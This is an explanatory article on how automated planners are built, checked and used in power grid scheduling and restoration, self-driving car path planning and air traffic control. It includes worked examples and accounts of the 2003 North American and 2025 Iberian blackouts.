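# Automated planning in power grids, self-driving cars and air traffic control: how it is used, assured, explained and verified

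## What an automated planner does and when its decisions affect safety

An automated planner is a program that chooses a course of action in advance, using a model of what actions do. Grid operators use planners every day to decide which power plants to switch on and for which hours. A driverless car runs one several times a second to choose its path over the next few seconds. In air traffic control, some planners determine which flights should wait on the ground when bad weather cuts an airport's capacity, and others issue instructions to pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. These programs come from disciplines that developed separately, and their internal designs are quite different. But they share a set of parts, and engineers can usually trace a bad decision to one of them.

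A machine needs to plan for itself when its tasks and surroundings vary more than a designer can cover in advance. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) gives driverless cars, energy plants and transport networks as examples. Many automated machines don't need to plan, and the textbook's examples of these are vending machines and driverless trains. They run without an operator, but their designers decided beforehand what they would do, and a person takes over when something happens outside the range the designers allowed for.

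### The parts of a planner

*Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) describes the system being planned for as Σ = (S, A, E, γ). S is the set of states the system can be in. A is the set of actions, which are changes that whoever carries out the plan can make. E is the set of events, which happen whether or not anyone planned them, such as a generator failing or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The function γ gives the set of states that may follow when an action or event occurs in a given state. If that set is empty for an action, the action is impossible in that state. The planning model consists of this description together with the constraints and the objective.

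A trip to the airport has all the parts. A traveller is at home at 8:00 (the estimated state) and must reach the airport by 9:45 (a constraint, which a plan has to satisfy whatever it costs). Among the plans that arrive in time, the traveller wants the cheapest (the objective). The model contains these actions:

- A bus to the central station takes 25 minutes and costs €3.
- A taxi to the station takes 10 minutes and costs €12.
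- Trains from the station to the airport leave at 8:20, 8:50 and 9:20, take 40 minutes and cost €10.
- A taxi all the way takes 50 minutes and costs €60.

The search tries combinations of these actions inside the model. The bus and the 8:50 train cost €13 and arrive at 9:30. A taxi and the 8:20 train cost €22 and arrive at 9:00. A taxi all the way costs €60 and arrives at 8:50. All three options meet the deadline, so the planner returns the cheapest sequence of actions, the bus and then the train, as the plan.

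LaValle (2006, *Planning Algorithms*, "A criterion") separates feasibility (finding any plan that reaches the goal) from optimality (finding the best one), and remarks that optimality is considerably harder for most problems. It matters a good deal for safety whether a requirement is a condition every plan must meet or only part of the objective used to rank plans. If the deadline moves to 9:15 and is a condition, the €13 plan is no longer allowed, so the planner picks the €22 one. If the programmer instead writes the deadline into the objective, as a charge of 50 cents for each minute of lateness, the bus and train cost €13 plus €7.50. That is still less than €22, so the planner delivers the traveller 15 minutes late. At €1 a minute it would not. When a safety requirement is written into the objective, whether the planner meets it can therefore depend on whether somebody set the charge correctly.

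The traveller then starts to execute the plan. At 8:40 the bus is stuck in traffic and will reach the station at 8:55, after the train has gone. The next train arrives at 10:00, which is too late. The planner searches again from the traveller's current position and finds a taxi that takes 45 minutes and arrives at 9:25. This is called replanning, and it works only while a good plan still exists. After 9:00, even the taxi would miss the deadline.

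Ghallab and colleagues compare several routines for deciding how often a machine should replan. The machine can make a new plan before every action, which suits fast-changing surroundings but makes it wait for the planner each time. It can follow a plan until a simulation shows that the rest will fail, which saves computing but may reveal the problem too late to fix easily. Or it can plan and act at the same time, taking each action from the newest plan available. Self-driving cars generally work in this last way. They also plan only part of the way ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan and plan again, which engineers call a receding horizon. Little is lost by discarding the later steps, because they are usually less reliable than the early ones.

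### Four families of planner

Symbolic planners work from hand-written models that list each action's preconditions and effects. In one of Ghallab and colleagues' robot examples, the action "take" requires that the robot and the object are in the same place and that the robot is carrying nothing. Its effect is that the robot holds the object. Many planners read such models in a common language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and search for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out. Nau points out that even very simple problems can have many more states than there are particles in the universe, so planners rely on heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal.

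For most of its history, this research concentrated on "classical" problems, in which the planner has complete knowledge, every action has one certain result, only the planner's actions change the world, and actions take no time. Nau lists eight such assumptions and observes that Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending, two of the field's practical successes, satisfy none of them. In *Model-Based Artificial Intelligence for Safe and Trusted Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2018 talk on the planning work at King's College London, Magazzeni names battery management, air traffic control and aircraft taxiing among the work's applications with outside partners, but does not say which, if any, went into daily operation.

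Mathematical optimisers do most of the planning on power grids. Here an engineer writes every decision as a number, for instance 1 if a plant is on in a given hour and 0 if it is off, with another number for its output. The problem then has the form

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, with some entries of x restricted to whole numbers,

where x lists the decisions, c their costs, and each row of A and b states one constraint. A common way to solve it is branch and bound. The solver splits the problem in two (plant 7 on, plant 7 off) and works out the lowest cost that each half could possibly achieve, by letting the on-off numbers take fractional values. It discards a half whose lowest possible cost exceeds that of a plan already in hand, and splits the rest again. When it stops, it reports its best plan together with a limit on how much cheaper any other plan could be. That limit is a mathematical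 guarantee, but it concerns the model only. If the model has the wrong demand forecast, the plan is the best answer to the wrong question.

For a car, the hard part of planning is geometry. Motion planners search a continuous space for a path that avoids collisions. LaValle introduces them with the Piano Mover's Problem, in which the planner has exact models of a house and a piano and must find a way to move the piano from one room to another. A car can also move only in the direction its rear wheels point, which is why parallel parking is awkward. At higher speeds, the planner must account for momentum as well, because the car cannot start or stop instantly. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey by researchers in Espírito Santo, Brazil, groups the methods into graph search, random sampling, curve fitting and numerical optimisation, and treats obstacle avoidance and vehicle control as separate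 later steps.

Policies computed or learned in advance make up the fourth family, and they do their searching before operation begins. A policy gives an action for every state, which helps when the results of actions are uncertain. In Nau's illustration, a robot that tries to drive to another location arrives with probability 0.999 and gets a flat tyre with probability 0.001. A program can work out the lowest expected cost V(s) of reaching the goal from each state s by solving

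V(s) = minₐ [ c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

that is, the cost c of an action a plus the expected cost from wherever it leads, with P the probability of each next state s′ and the sum running over all of them. It stores the best action for each state, and in operation the machine only has to look up the answer. Some systems that prevent mid-air collisions use a table of this kind. Where nobody knows the probabilities, a program can learn a policy from trials instead, by reinforcement learning, and some developers of self-driving cars train neural networks that produce the car's path directly. A learned policy may contain no model that an engineer can read. It is a borderline case of planning for that reason, and a hard one to verify.

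Researchers have traditionally used "AI planning" to mean symbolic planning, together with policies for problems with uncertain outcomes. Most planners now used in the three sectors come from other fields. Those for the grid and much of air traffic flow management come from operations research (the mathematics of allocating limited resources), and those for cars come from robotics and control engineering. Nau wrote in 2007 that the research groups in these fields often barely overlapped and had their own terms and ideas of what matters. Their mathematics is more closely related. As Ghallab and colleagues note, most search methods in symbolic planning are special cases of branch and bound, and some symbolic planners pass their problem to an integer-programming solver. The field has also widened, and Hector Geffner, a planning researcher at RWTH Aachen, credits the newest textbook by Ghallab,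 Nau and Traverso with joining classical planning to reinforcement learning and robotics.

The old division still matters in practice because much of the research on explaining plans and proving them correct assumes a symbolic planner with a readable action model. Those results may not apply to a grid optimiser or a car's path planner, so each case has to be checked separately.

### What makes a planner safety-critical

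A navigation app is a planner, and its mistakes can make someone late. A planner becomes safety-critical when a bad plan can injure people or cut off something their lives depend on, and nothing else is certain to stop the plan first. How critical it is depends on how much harm is possible, how much time there is to correct a mistake, and whether a person has to accept the plan before it takes effect.

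The important time limit is the last moment when a correction would still help, which can come long before the end of the planner's horizon. The traveller's chance to recover ended at 9:00, 45 minutes before the deadline. A large thermal power plant can take many hours to start, so a schedule that leaves it off may be impossible to fix long before demand peaks in the evening. Ghallab and colleagues observe that a complete plan is needed before acting when actions are risky or irreversible, and is feasible when the surroundings are predictable. City traffic is both risky and unpredictable, so a car cannot have the complete plan that its risks seem to require.

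LaValle notes that an algorithm carries out most plans, but that the user can also be a human, as with a program that recommends investments. An advisory planner's output takes effect only when a person accepts it, while an automatic planner sends its output straight to the machinery. A planner whose plans go ahead unless somebody objects in time counts as automatic, since a distracted operator would let everything through. The safety of an advisory planner still depends on how well the person can recognise a bad plan in the time available, which varies a great deal between a scheduling office and a cockpit.

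The table sets the main uses side by side. The horizons are typical orders of magnitude, and practice differs between countries and companies.

| Sector | Planner's task | Time horizon | Who executes the plan | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Choose which plants to switch on (unit commitment) | About a day | Plant operators, on the grid operator's instructions | Too little power or overloaded lines, and a widespread blackout |
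| Power grids | Set the output of the plants that are running | Minutes to an hour | Plants, largely through automatic signals | The same, with less time to react |
| Self-driving cars | Choose the car's path and speed | Seconds | The car's own control software | A fatal collision |
| Air traffic: flow | Match flights to airport and airspace capacity | Hours | Traffic managers, airlines and crews | Usually delay; at worst, more aircraft in one area than controllers can handle safely |
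| Air traffic: separation | Keep aircraft a minimum distance apart | Minutes, or under a minute in an emergency | Controllers and pilots | A mid-air collision |

Of the systems in this table, only the car regularly plans just seconds ahead and acts without a person accepting the plan. If an air traffic flow plan is bad, controllers and pilots can still intervene before it leads to an accident. Power grids fall between the two because people oversee the schedule, but a fault can spread through the network faster than they can act.

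### Four ways a decision can go wrong

Ghallab and colleagues warn that a planning model is almost never a fully accurate description of the environment, so a plan that reaches the goal in the model may fail to reach it in the world. An inaccurate model is one of four sources of bad decisions, and the airport trip can illustrate each.

- **Wrong state estimate.** The traveller's clock is half an hour slow. It is really 8:30, the bus arrives at 8:55, and the train has left.
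- **Wrong model or objective.** The timetable in the model is for weekdays, today is Sunday, and there is no 8:50 train. Or the timetable is right but the objective counts only the fare, so the planner ignores the risk of a tight connection.
- **Wrong search result.** State and model are both correct, but the program has a bug or runs out of time. It returns a plan that breaks a constraint, or a needlessly expensive one, or reports that no plan exists.
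- **Wrong execution.** The plan is good and the traveller boards the right bus in the wrong direction.

Accident investigators can easily describe the same failure as an error in the state estimate or as an error in the model or objective, so a rule is needed to separate them. A mistake about the current situation belongs to the state estimate, while a mistake about how the situation will change, or about what counts as a good result, belongs to the model or objective. If a car's sensors miss a cyclist, the state estimate is wrong. If they detect the cyclist but the car wrongly predicts that she will stop, the model is wrong.

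Ghallab and colleagues also list things that can go wrong when a robot has to fetch an object. Its gripper slips on a doorknob, somebody loads another item onto it in the corridor, it drives to the wrong room, or the object is not where the robot's starting information placed it. In each case, the search worked and the plan was correct for the problem the robot was given, so such failures are hard to find by checking the planner's calculations.

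Different checks therefore catch different errors. Replaying a plan in the planner's own model can expose a faulty search, but it repeats any mistake in the model. A more detailed simulation, for example of the physics, may reveal that the model was too crude, but it needs more computing time than the planner has. Comparing sensor readings with the plan's predictions can catch errors in execution, and sometimes errors in the model, but only after the machine has begun to act. If the sensors are wrong, that comparison can look normal.

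## How planners schedule, secure and restore electricity grids

Grids store very little energy, so the output of power plants has to match demand from one second to the next. Operators do this in stages. The day before, they decide which plants to switch on, a step called unit commitment. During the day, they reset the output of the running plants every few minutes, which is called dispatch. Between resets, a program tests whether the grid could lose any single component and stay within its limits. Automatic controls at the plants correct any remaining imbalance. Each stage depends on earlier decisions, so a dispatch program can't use a gas plant that hasn't been started.

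### Choosing the plants

Unit commitment is an optimisation with on-off decisions, of the sort that branch and bound solves. For each plant g and hour t, let u(g,t) be 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. Let v(g,t) be 1 if it starts up in that hour, and let p(g,t) be its output in megawatts. The program then minimises, over all plants and hours,

Σ [ c(g)·p(g,t) + f(g)·u(g,t) + s(g)·v(g,t) ],

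where c is the cost of each megawatt-hour, f the hourly cost of keeping the plant running and s the cost of a start. The main constraints are:

- **Power balance.** Σ p(g,t) = D(t), with D the forecast demand.
- **Plant limits.** Pmin(g)·u(g,t) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ Pmax(g)·u(g,t), so a plant that is off produces nothing and a plant that is on produces at least its minimum.
- **Starts.** v(g,t) ≥ u(g,t) − u(g,t−1).
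- **Line limits.** −F(l) ≤ flow(l,t) ≤ F(l) for every line l.
- **N-1 security.** The same limits on flow(l,t), recalculated for the loss of each component k in turn.

A real model also limits how fast a plant can change its output and how soon it can stop after starting, and requires some capacity to be kept in reserve.

N-1 constraints account for most of the problem's size. A grid with 3,000 lines has about 216 million of them over a day (3,000 × 3,000 × 24), one for each combination of line, lost line and hour. Very few affect the answer, so the software usually solves the problem with a handful, checks the answer against the rest, adds any it violates and solves again.

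Dispatch is the same problem with the on-off decisions already made. It has no whole-number variables, so it is much easier to solve, and the large US markets solve it every five minutes. Those markets also handle commitment and grid limits in one optimisation. Most of Europe separates the two. A power exchange first matches offers with demand while ignoring most of the lines inside each country, and the grid operator then changes the result until the grid can carry it.

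### What N-1 security costs

In a simple example, a town needs 150 MW. Two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect it to remote plants that produce power at $20/MWh. A local plant can produce power at $60/MWh. With both lines working, the town can import all its power. Each line carries 75 MW, and the cost is 150 × $20 = $3,000 an hour.

If one line trips, its 75 MW moves to the other, which then carries 150 MW, 50% more than its rating. N-1 security rules out any plan that allows this, so the town can import only the 100 MW that one line can carry, and the local plant supplies the other 50 MW. The cost becomes 100 × $20 + 50 × $60 = $5,000 an hour. This is $2,000 an hour more than the town would pay without the security requirement, although on most days neither line trips.

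The price of the constraint is the saving from one more megawatt of secure import. Call the remote power r and the local power q. The problem is to minimise 20r + 60q subject to r + q = 150 and r ≤ 100. Give the balance a price λ and the import limit a price μ. When both sources are in use at the optimum, their costs must satisfy

60 = λ and 20 = λ − μ,

so λ = 60 and μ = 40. Another megawatt of demand in the town costs $60, because only the local plant can supply it, and another megawatt of secure import would save $40. Multiplying $40 by the 50 MW that the constraint shuts out gives back the $2,000. Without N-1 the import limit is 200 MW, which the town never reaches, so μ is zero and λ is 20. Such prices can also serve as explanations of a schedule.

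These prices can mislead when the schedule includes on-off decisions. If the local plant can't run below 70 MW, for example, imports fall to 80 MW and the cost rises to $5,800 an hour. The 100 MW import limit is no longer binding, so its price is zero, even though N-1 security is the only reason the expensive plant is running.

Operators can sometimes secure the grid more cheaply by planning their corrective response in advance. If each line can carry 150 MW for fifteen minutes without damage, and the local plant can reach 50 MW in that time, the town can import all its power. The saving depends on that response working at short notice.

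### Checking the grid as it is

The day-ahead schedule meets the N-1 constraints for forecast conditions, and real-time contingency analysis repeats the test for current conditions. Instruments send measurements every few seconds, some of them missing or contradictory, and a program called a state estimator finds the set of voltages and flows that fits them best. Every few minutes, the contingency program uses this estimate to simulate the loss of each line, transformer and generator in turn, recalculates the flows and voltages, and lists any violations. The program is advisory; an engineer reads the list and decides whether to change the dispatch, switch a line or wait.

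Failures in state estimation and contingency analysis contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its final report (2004) that MISO, the coordinator for much of the Midwest, had no effective state estimation or contingency analysis from 12:15 until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. The estimator's data did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected this by hand but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. At FirstEnergy, the utility where the trouble started, a software fault had disabled the control-room alarms. The people who could have acted lacked a correct picture of the grid, and the optimisation itself played no part in the failure.

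### What the scheduling model leaves out

The active power on an alternating-current line, which is the part that does useful work, is roughly

P = (V₁V₂/x)·sin δ,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, x is the line's reactance and δ is the angle between the two voltage waves. Scheduling programs commonly replace this with P = δ/x, which keeps every constraint linear. The replacement assumes that δ is small and that all voltages sit at their nominal value. The first assumption costs little, since even at 30 degrees the error is about 5%. The second removes a whole class of failures from the model.

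Lines and machines also exchange reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle and affects voltage. A surplus raises the voltage, and if the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects power plants. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce a surplus, which suitably controlled generators or coils called shunt reactors can absorb. The linear model includes none of this, so a schedule can respect every line limit and still leave operators unable to keep the voltage down.

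The model also compares only the steady states before and after a fault, so it can miss a collapse in the seconds between, when generators swing against each other and protection devices trip. Forecasts add further errors, which operators cover with reserve capacity.

Operators deal with these gaps through separate studies and extra rules. To control voltage, they commonly require certain plants in certain areas to be on, whatever the market chose. This requirement enters the optimisation as another constraint on u(g,t). The number of running plants is then a proxy for physics that the model doesn't contain, which works as long as the plants behave as the operator expects.

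### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Two official investigations followed, one by a Spanish government committee, which reported in June 2025, and one by a 49-member European panel, which reported in March 2026. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the European panel, which also included people from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

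According to the Spanish government's report, the power exchange cleared the market for 28 April around midday on the 27th. Red Eléctrica then adjusted the result for the needs of the grid and published a workable schedule at 14:43. To prevent overloads, it capped renewable output in the provinces of Toledo and Ciudad Real, and the next morning it added a cap in Extremadura to meet N-1. To control voltage during the day, it required ten plants to run, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, spread across eight zones because voltage has to be controlled locally. Two of these plants were in the south-west. Two more plants were running for other reasons, so the schedule had twelve thermal units able to regulate voltage around midday.

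One of the two south-western units broke down, and its owner declared it unavailable at 19:47 that evening. At 20:36 Red Eléctrica arranged for another plant to stay on in its place, but only for a few hours, the last ending at 9:00 the next morning. Red Eléctrica later told the committee that voltages had been normal, that it had expected enough voltage control for the following hours, and that days with a similar set of plants had gone well. Eleven thermal units were running at 12:30, and the committee found no other day in 2025 with so few.

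At 12:03 the grid's voltage and frequency began to oscillate. The committee linked the first oscillation to the unusual behaviour of a single solar plant. Red Eléctrica reconnected lines and reduced exports, which calmed the oscillations but also raised voltage, according to the final report as recounted in POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Red Eléctrica also ordered another plant in the south to start, choosing the one that could connect soonest. That plant needed an hour and a half, but the grid collapsed about half an hour after the first oscillation.

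ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that the remaining equipment did not hold the voltage because Spanish operators switched shunt reactors by hand and did not have time to connect them all. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was dipping, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, notes that automatic switching of such devices was not widespread in Spain, and that the country had a persistent overvoltage problem before that day.

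Renewable plants, which provided 82% of generation at the time according to the British grid operator NESO, were not required to regulate voltage dynamically. Many ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, which the government's report gives as the edge of the permitted range, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of active power. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, they would have stopped absorbing about 100 megavars at that setting, while the grid needed more absorption.

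Voltage rose, and plants began to disconnect to prevent damage to their equipment. A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and within two seconds another 928 MW across several provinces. Every disconnection removed some absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronisation with the rest of Europe. The automatic defences then cut off customers, as they would in a shortage of power. The government's committee observes that this may have made matters worse, because it reduced the load on the lines.

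Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, which left little margin below the level at which plants disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. ENTSO-E's panel also found that many plants' protection settings either did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

Neither the panel's chain of causes nor the government's conclusions include a fault in scheduling software. The committee's cybersecurity group gathered about 133 gigabytes of data and found no sign of an attack. The investigators mostly fault the plants and rules that the schedule depended on. Conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected, and the committee singles out one in the south whose absorption had no visible relation to the voltage. Under the rule, these plants were supposed to follow the requested value at least 75% of the time, but there was no standard for how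 quickly they should react and no financial penalty. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount they were getting.

The parties, which both have money and reputation at stake, still disagree about the schedule. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that a series of events took the system far beyond what N-1 security covers. In an English summary of its findings, the operator says the plants it had scheduled were sufficient for dynamic voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, who heads the association of Spain's large utilities, blames the operator for running that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning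 machines, mainly in conventional plants) and for not acting on earlier warnings.

The N-1 defence is fair for the final minute, when plants were tripping one after another, but weaker for the evening before. N-1 is meant to cover the loss of one scheduled plant, and the operator had almost seventeen hours to restore its margin but decided it didn't need to. It is harder to say whether a twelfth unit would have saved the grid, since the eleven that were running fell short of what the operator had assumed. The Spanish plan could require a plant to be on, but it had no reliable way to make sure the plant then did the job it was scheduled for.

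On 12 June 2025 the Spanish authorities changed the rules so that renewable plants can help control voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. The European panel recommends going further by replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control, improving live monitoring and setting a common operating range of 380 to 420 kV.

### Getting the lights back on

After a total blackout, operators follow a restoration plan that people wrote in advance. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that don't and with power from neighbouring countries. They build small live islands around these sources, use them to start larger plants, add customers in steps to keep each island balanced, and then join the islands. On 28 April the first islands were in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia. Operators had restored 99.95% of demand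 by 7:00 the next morning.

Parts of the restoration plan failed. The Spanish government's committee found that several plants required to start without outside power couldn't do so stably and had to wait for it. Distribution companies couldn't operate some of their substations remotely and had to send crews by road. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that the restoration process has never been fully tested. Operators can't realistically black out a country to test a restoration plan, so many of its assumptions are still unproven when they have to use it.

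Smaller faults are far more common, and some utilities let software handle them alone. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration. For example, a feeder, the line that serves a neighbourhood, might have four sections of 1,000 customers each. A breaker connects it to the substation, a switch separates each section from the next, and an open switch at the far end leads to a neighbouring feeder. A tree then falls on section 2.

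1. The breaker detects the surge of current and opens, and all 4,000 customers lose power. It closes again briefly in case the tree has dropped clear, then stays open.
2. The software compares the sensors at the switches. The one between sections 1 and 2 recorded the surge and the one between 2 and 3 did not, so the fault is in section 2.
3. It opens the switches on both sides of section 2.
4. It closes the breaker, and section 1 has power again.
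5. It compares the demand of sections 3 and 4 with the spare capacity of the neighbouring feeder. If there is enough, it closes the switch at the far end and both sections return. If there is enough for only one, it first separates them and restores section 4, which is next to the neighbour.
6. A crew removes the tree, repairs the line and returns the switches to their usual positions.

If all goes well, 3,000 of the 4,000 customers have power again before the crew sets out. The fifth step is a small planning problem with its own line limits. A wrong sensor reading in the second step could cause the software to send power into a damaged line, so some utilities require an operator to approve the switching.

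EPB, the public utility of Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed about 1,200 automatic switches that act on local measurements and messages from neighbouring switches. The US Department of Energy, which had helped to pay for the project, reported that during a windstorm on 5 July 2012 automatic switching cut the number of customers without power from 80,000 to fewer than 40,000 within two seconds. The remaining customers had to wait for repairs, because switches can only route power around damage where an undamaged route exists. The evidence comes from one storm and from a source with an interest in a good result, though customers without power are simple to count.

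### Symbolic planners and learned controllers

Control rooms use mixed-integer optimisers, dispatch programs and contingency analysis every day, and many utilities use automatic restoration on their feeders. The symbolic planners and learned controllers described here are research prototypes, and their results come from simulation.

Supply restoration attracted planning researchers early because the planner must act without knowing exactly where the fault is or which switches work. Thiébaux and Cordier (2001), in *Supply Restoration in Power Distribution Systems*, proposed it as a benchmark for planning under uncertainty. In their version, sensors can give false readings, and a switch can fail to move, or fail to move while reporting that it has. The planner learns more only by acting, but a switching sequence that is right for one possible state of the network may send power into the fault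 in another. A simplified version, with full knowledge of the network, became a test problem in the 2004 International Planning Competition.

For unit commitment, symbolic planning faces strong competition from established optimisers. *Solving Realistic Unit Commitment Problems Using Temporal Planning* (Piacentini, Magazzeni, Long and colleagues, 2016) increased the number of generating units a planner could handle from fewer than 10 to more than 400, with schedules almost as good as those from mixed-integer programming. That is a large improvement in scale, but it gives a grid operator no reason to switch from mixed-integer programming. The researchers argued for continuing the work because planning languages might express problems that mixed-integer models can't.

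Voltage control is a better candidate because the order and timing of actions matter. Piacentini, Alimisis, Fox and Long (2015) planned changes to transformer settings and equipment switching over a day of forecast demand to keep voltage within its limits. PDDL cannot easily express the equations of alternating current, so their planner called a separate power-flow program to calculate each action's effects. This accounts for physics that the linear scheduling model omits, but the plan still relies on the forecasts and assumes that equipment responds as expected.

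Learned controllers mostly work on a different problem, relieving overloaded lines by rearranging connections inside substations. This costs almost nothing, while changing the output of power plants means paying for more expensive electricity, as in the town with two lines. The number of choices makes the problem difficult. A substation with two busbars (the conductors that lines connect to) and ten connected elements has 2⁹, or 512, distinct arrangements, and an operator can combine arrangements across substations.

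RTE, the French grid operator, built the open-source simulator Grid2Op for this research and has used it in a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". A program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps over several days, while demand and renewable output change and lines fail. The run ends early if the grid collapses. In the 2020 edition, a team from Baidu won both tracks, one with an opponent that attacked lines and one with a growing share of renewables. Successful entries typically left the grid alone until a line came near its limit. A trained neural network then proposed a short list of actions, and the program simulated each one with an explicit grid model before choosing.

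Later work has improved results by training on better examples. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter, Lehna and colleagues (2025) had a program try out many actions in simulation, then trained a neural network on all the actions that worked. Earlier methods had kept only the best one. The network performed 17% better than the program it had learned from. That program looks only one step ahead, so the result doesn't show how the network would compare with an experienced engineer.

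AIPlan4Grid connects the same simulator to symbolic planners, which search for sequences of grid actions with readable preconditions and effects. It grew out of AIPlan4EU, a European project that built a common software interface for planners. AI4REALNET, an EU project that began in 2023, uses Grid2Op alongside simulators of railways and air traffic. It studies both programs that advise an operator and programs that act alone. Its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, which gives the work a route into control rooms that the competitions lacked.

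Good scores in Grid2Op are weak evidence that a planner could handle an event like the Iberian blackout. The simulator calculates a steady state every five minutes. According to POWER magazine, Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, so the whole cascade would happen between two of the planner's decisions.

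## How a self-driving car plans its path

A self-driving car's planner has a fraction of a second to produce a plan, whereas scheduling software for a power grid can take minutes. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second, and its software can only estimate what the people around it will do next. The planner therefore uses a receding horizon, which means that it plans several seconds ahead and keeps replanning as the car moves.

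### One planning cycle

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street. The car can wait behind it, or cross the centre line and pass. In a traditional design, one cycle runs like this:

1. Software combines the sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The list includes the van, 30 metres ahead, and an oncoming car 250 metres away.
2. A prediction program estimates where each object could be over the next eight seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, and the oncoming car will probably keep its speed.
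3. The navigation program supplies the route, which continues straight on, so turning off to avoid the van would mean a detour.
4. The planner lists the possible manoeuvres, here waiting and passing.
5. For each manoeuvre it generates many candidate trajectories. A trajectory gives the car's position and speed at every moment, so two candidates can follow the same curve at different speeds.
6. It discards the candidates that break a constraint, such as one that swings back too early and clips the van. From the rest it selects the one with the lowest cost.
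7. A controller turns the selected trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects the car when it drifts off the line.
8. A tenth of a second later the car has moved up to 1.4 metres and has new sensor readings, and the cycle starts again.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three levels: the route, the behaviour (waiting or passing) and the motion. Behaviour planners often use probability models like the one in Nau's flat-tyre example. Some of these models allow for facts the car cannot observe, such as whether the van's driver is about to leave.

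Symbolic planners play little part in planning a self-driving car's path. In *Risk-Aware HTN Planning Domain Models for Autonomous Vehicles and Satellites*, Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello call existing symbolic models of self-driving cars "rather scarce". Their research model breaks driving tasks into subtasks and gives the actions uncertain costs.

### Waiting or passing

Motion planning has to balance safety, comfort, efficiency and progress along the route, as *VLMPlanner* (2025) describes it. A typical planner does this with a weighted sum. For each trajectory τ it calculates

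J(τ) = w₁·T + w₂·D + w₃·G + w₄·L,

where T is the time lost, D the discomfort from braking and swerving, G the shortfall in clearance from other objects, and L the time spent over the centre line, which stands here for compliance with traffic rules. The planner minimises J subject to two constraints. The trajectory must obey the car's equations of motion, including its limits on steering and acceleration, and the car must never overlap the predicted position of another object.

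With illustrative numbers for the next eight seconds, the best waiting trajectory and the best passing trajectory compare as follows.

| Term | Weight | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, in seconds | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Discomfort, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clearance below 1 metre, in steps of 10 cm | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Time over the centre line, in seconds | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **17** | **13** |

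The car passes. If an engineer raises the last weight from 1 to 3, the cost of passing rises to 21 and the car waits. The two options tie at a weight of 2. The street is the same in each case, and both trajectories satisfy every constraint.

With the higher weight, the car never moves if the van is parked for the afternoon, because every cycle produces the same totals, 17 for waiting and 21 for passing. One remedy is to add a penalty for time already spent waiting. At 0.1 per second, the car would pass after 40 seconds. Somebody has to choose that number too, and the penalty also applies when the van has stopped for a child crossing in front of it.

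A strict priority ordering avoids such trades. The engineer ranks the terms, say centre line first, then clearance, time and comfort. The planner compares two trajectories on the first term and moves to the next only if they tie. Here it chooses to wait, because waiting puts the car over the line for 0 seconds and the alternative for 4, and no amount of saved time can reverse that. Anyone who reads the ranking can tell which terms the planner will sacrifice for others.

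But a strict ordering keeps the car behind the parked van forever. It also lets a trivial difference in a high-ranking term, such as a tenth of a second over the line, outweigh an hour's delay. Engineers can add tolerances and exceptions, such as permission to cross the line around a stationary obstacle when the view ahead is clear, but the exceptions are then the hard part to design.

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), uses a similar case to argue against hand-written costs altogether. In his example, a Tesla steers into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would normally penalise driving in that lane, and would have to weigh the penalty against the unpleasantness of driving through the puddle. He makes the same point about braking, where the right balance between stopping gently and stopping late varies with speed and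 situation. This is a good argument against a single fixed set of weights, but a network trained on human driving still makes these trade-offs, and engineers cannot look up how much importance it gives to each consideration.

### Predicting people who react

On a busy road, other drivers react to what the car does, but the cycle above predicts their movements before it plans the car's path, so the prediction can't include those reactions. Suppose the car needs a 30-metre gap to change lanes, and the gap beside it is 20 metres. Many drivers behind such a gap would slow down if the car signalled and moved towards the line. But if the prediction has the driver holding a steady speed, every lane change breaks the no-collision constraint and the car stays in its lane.

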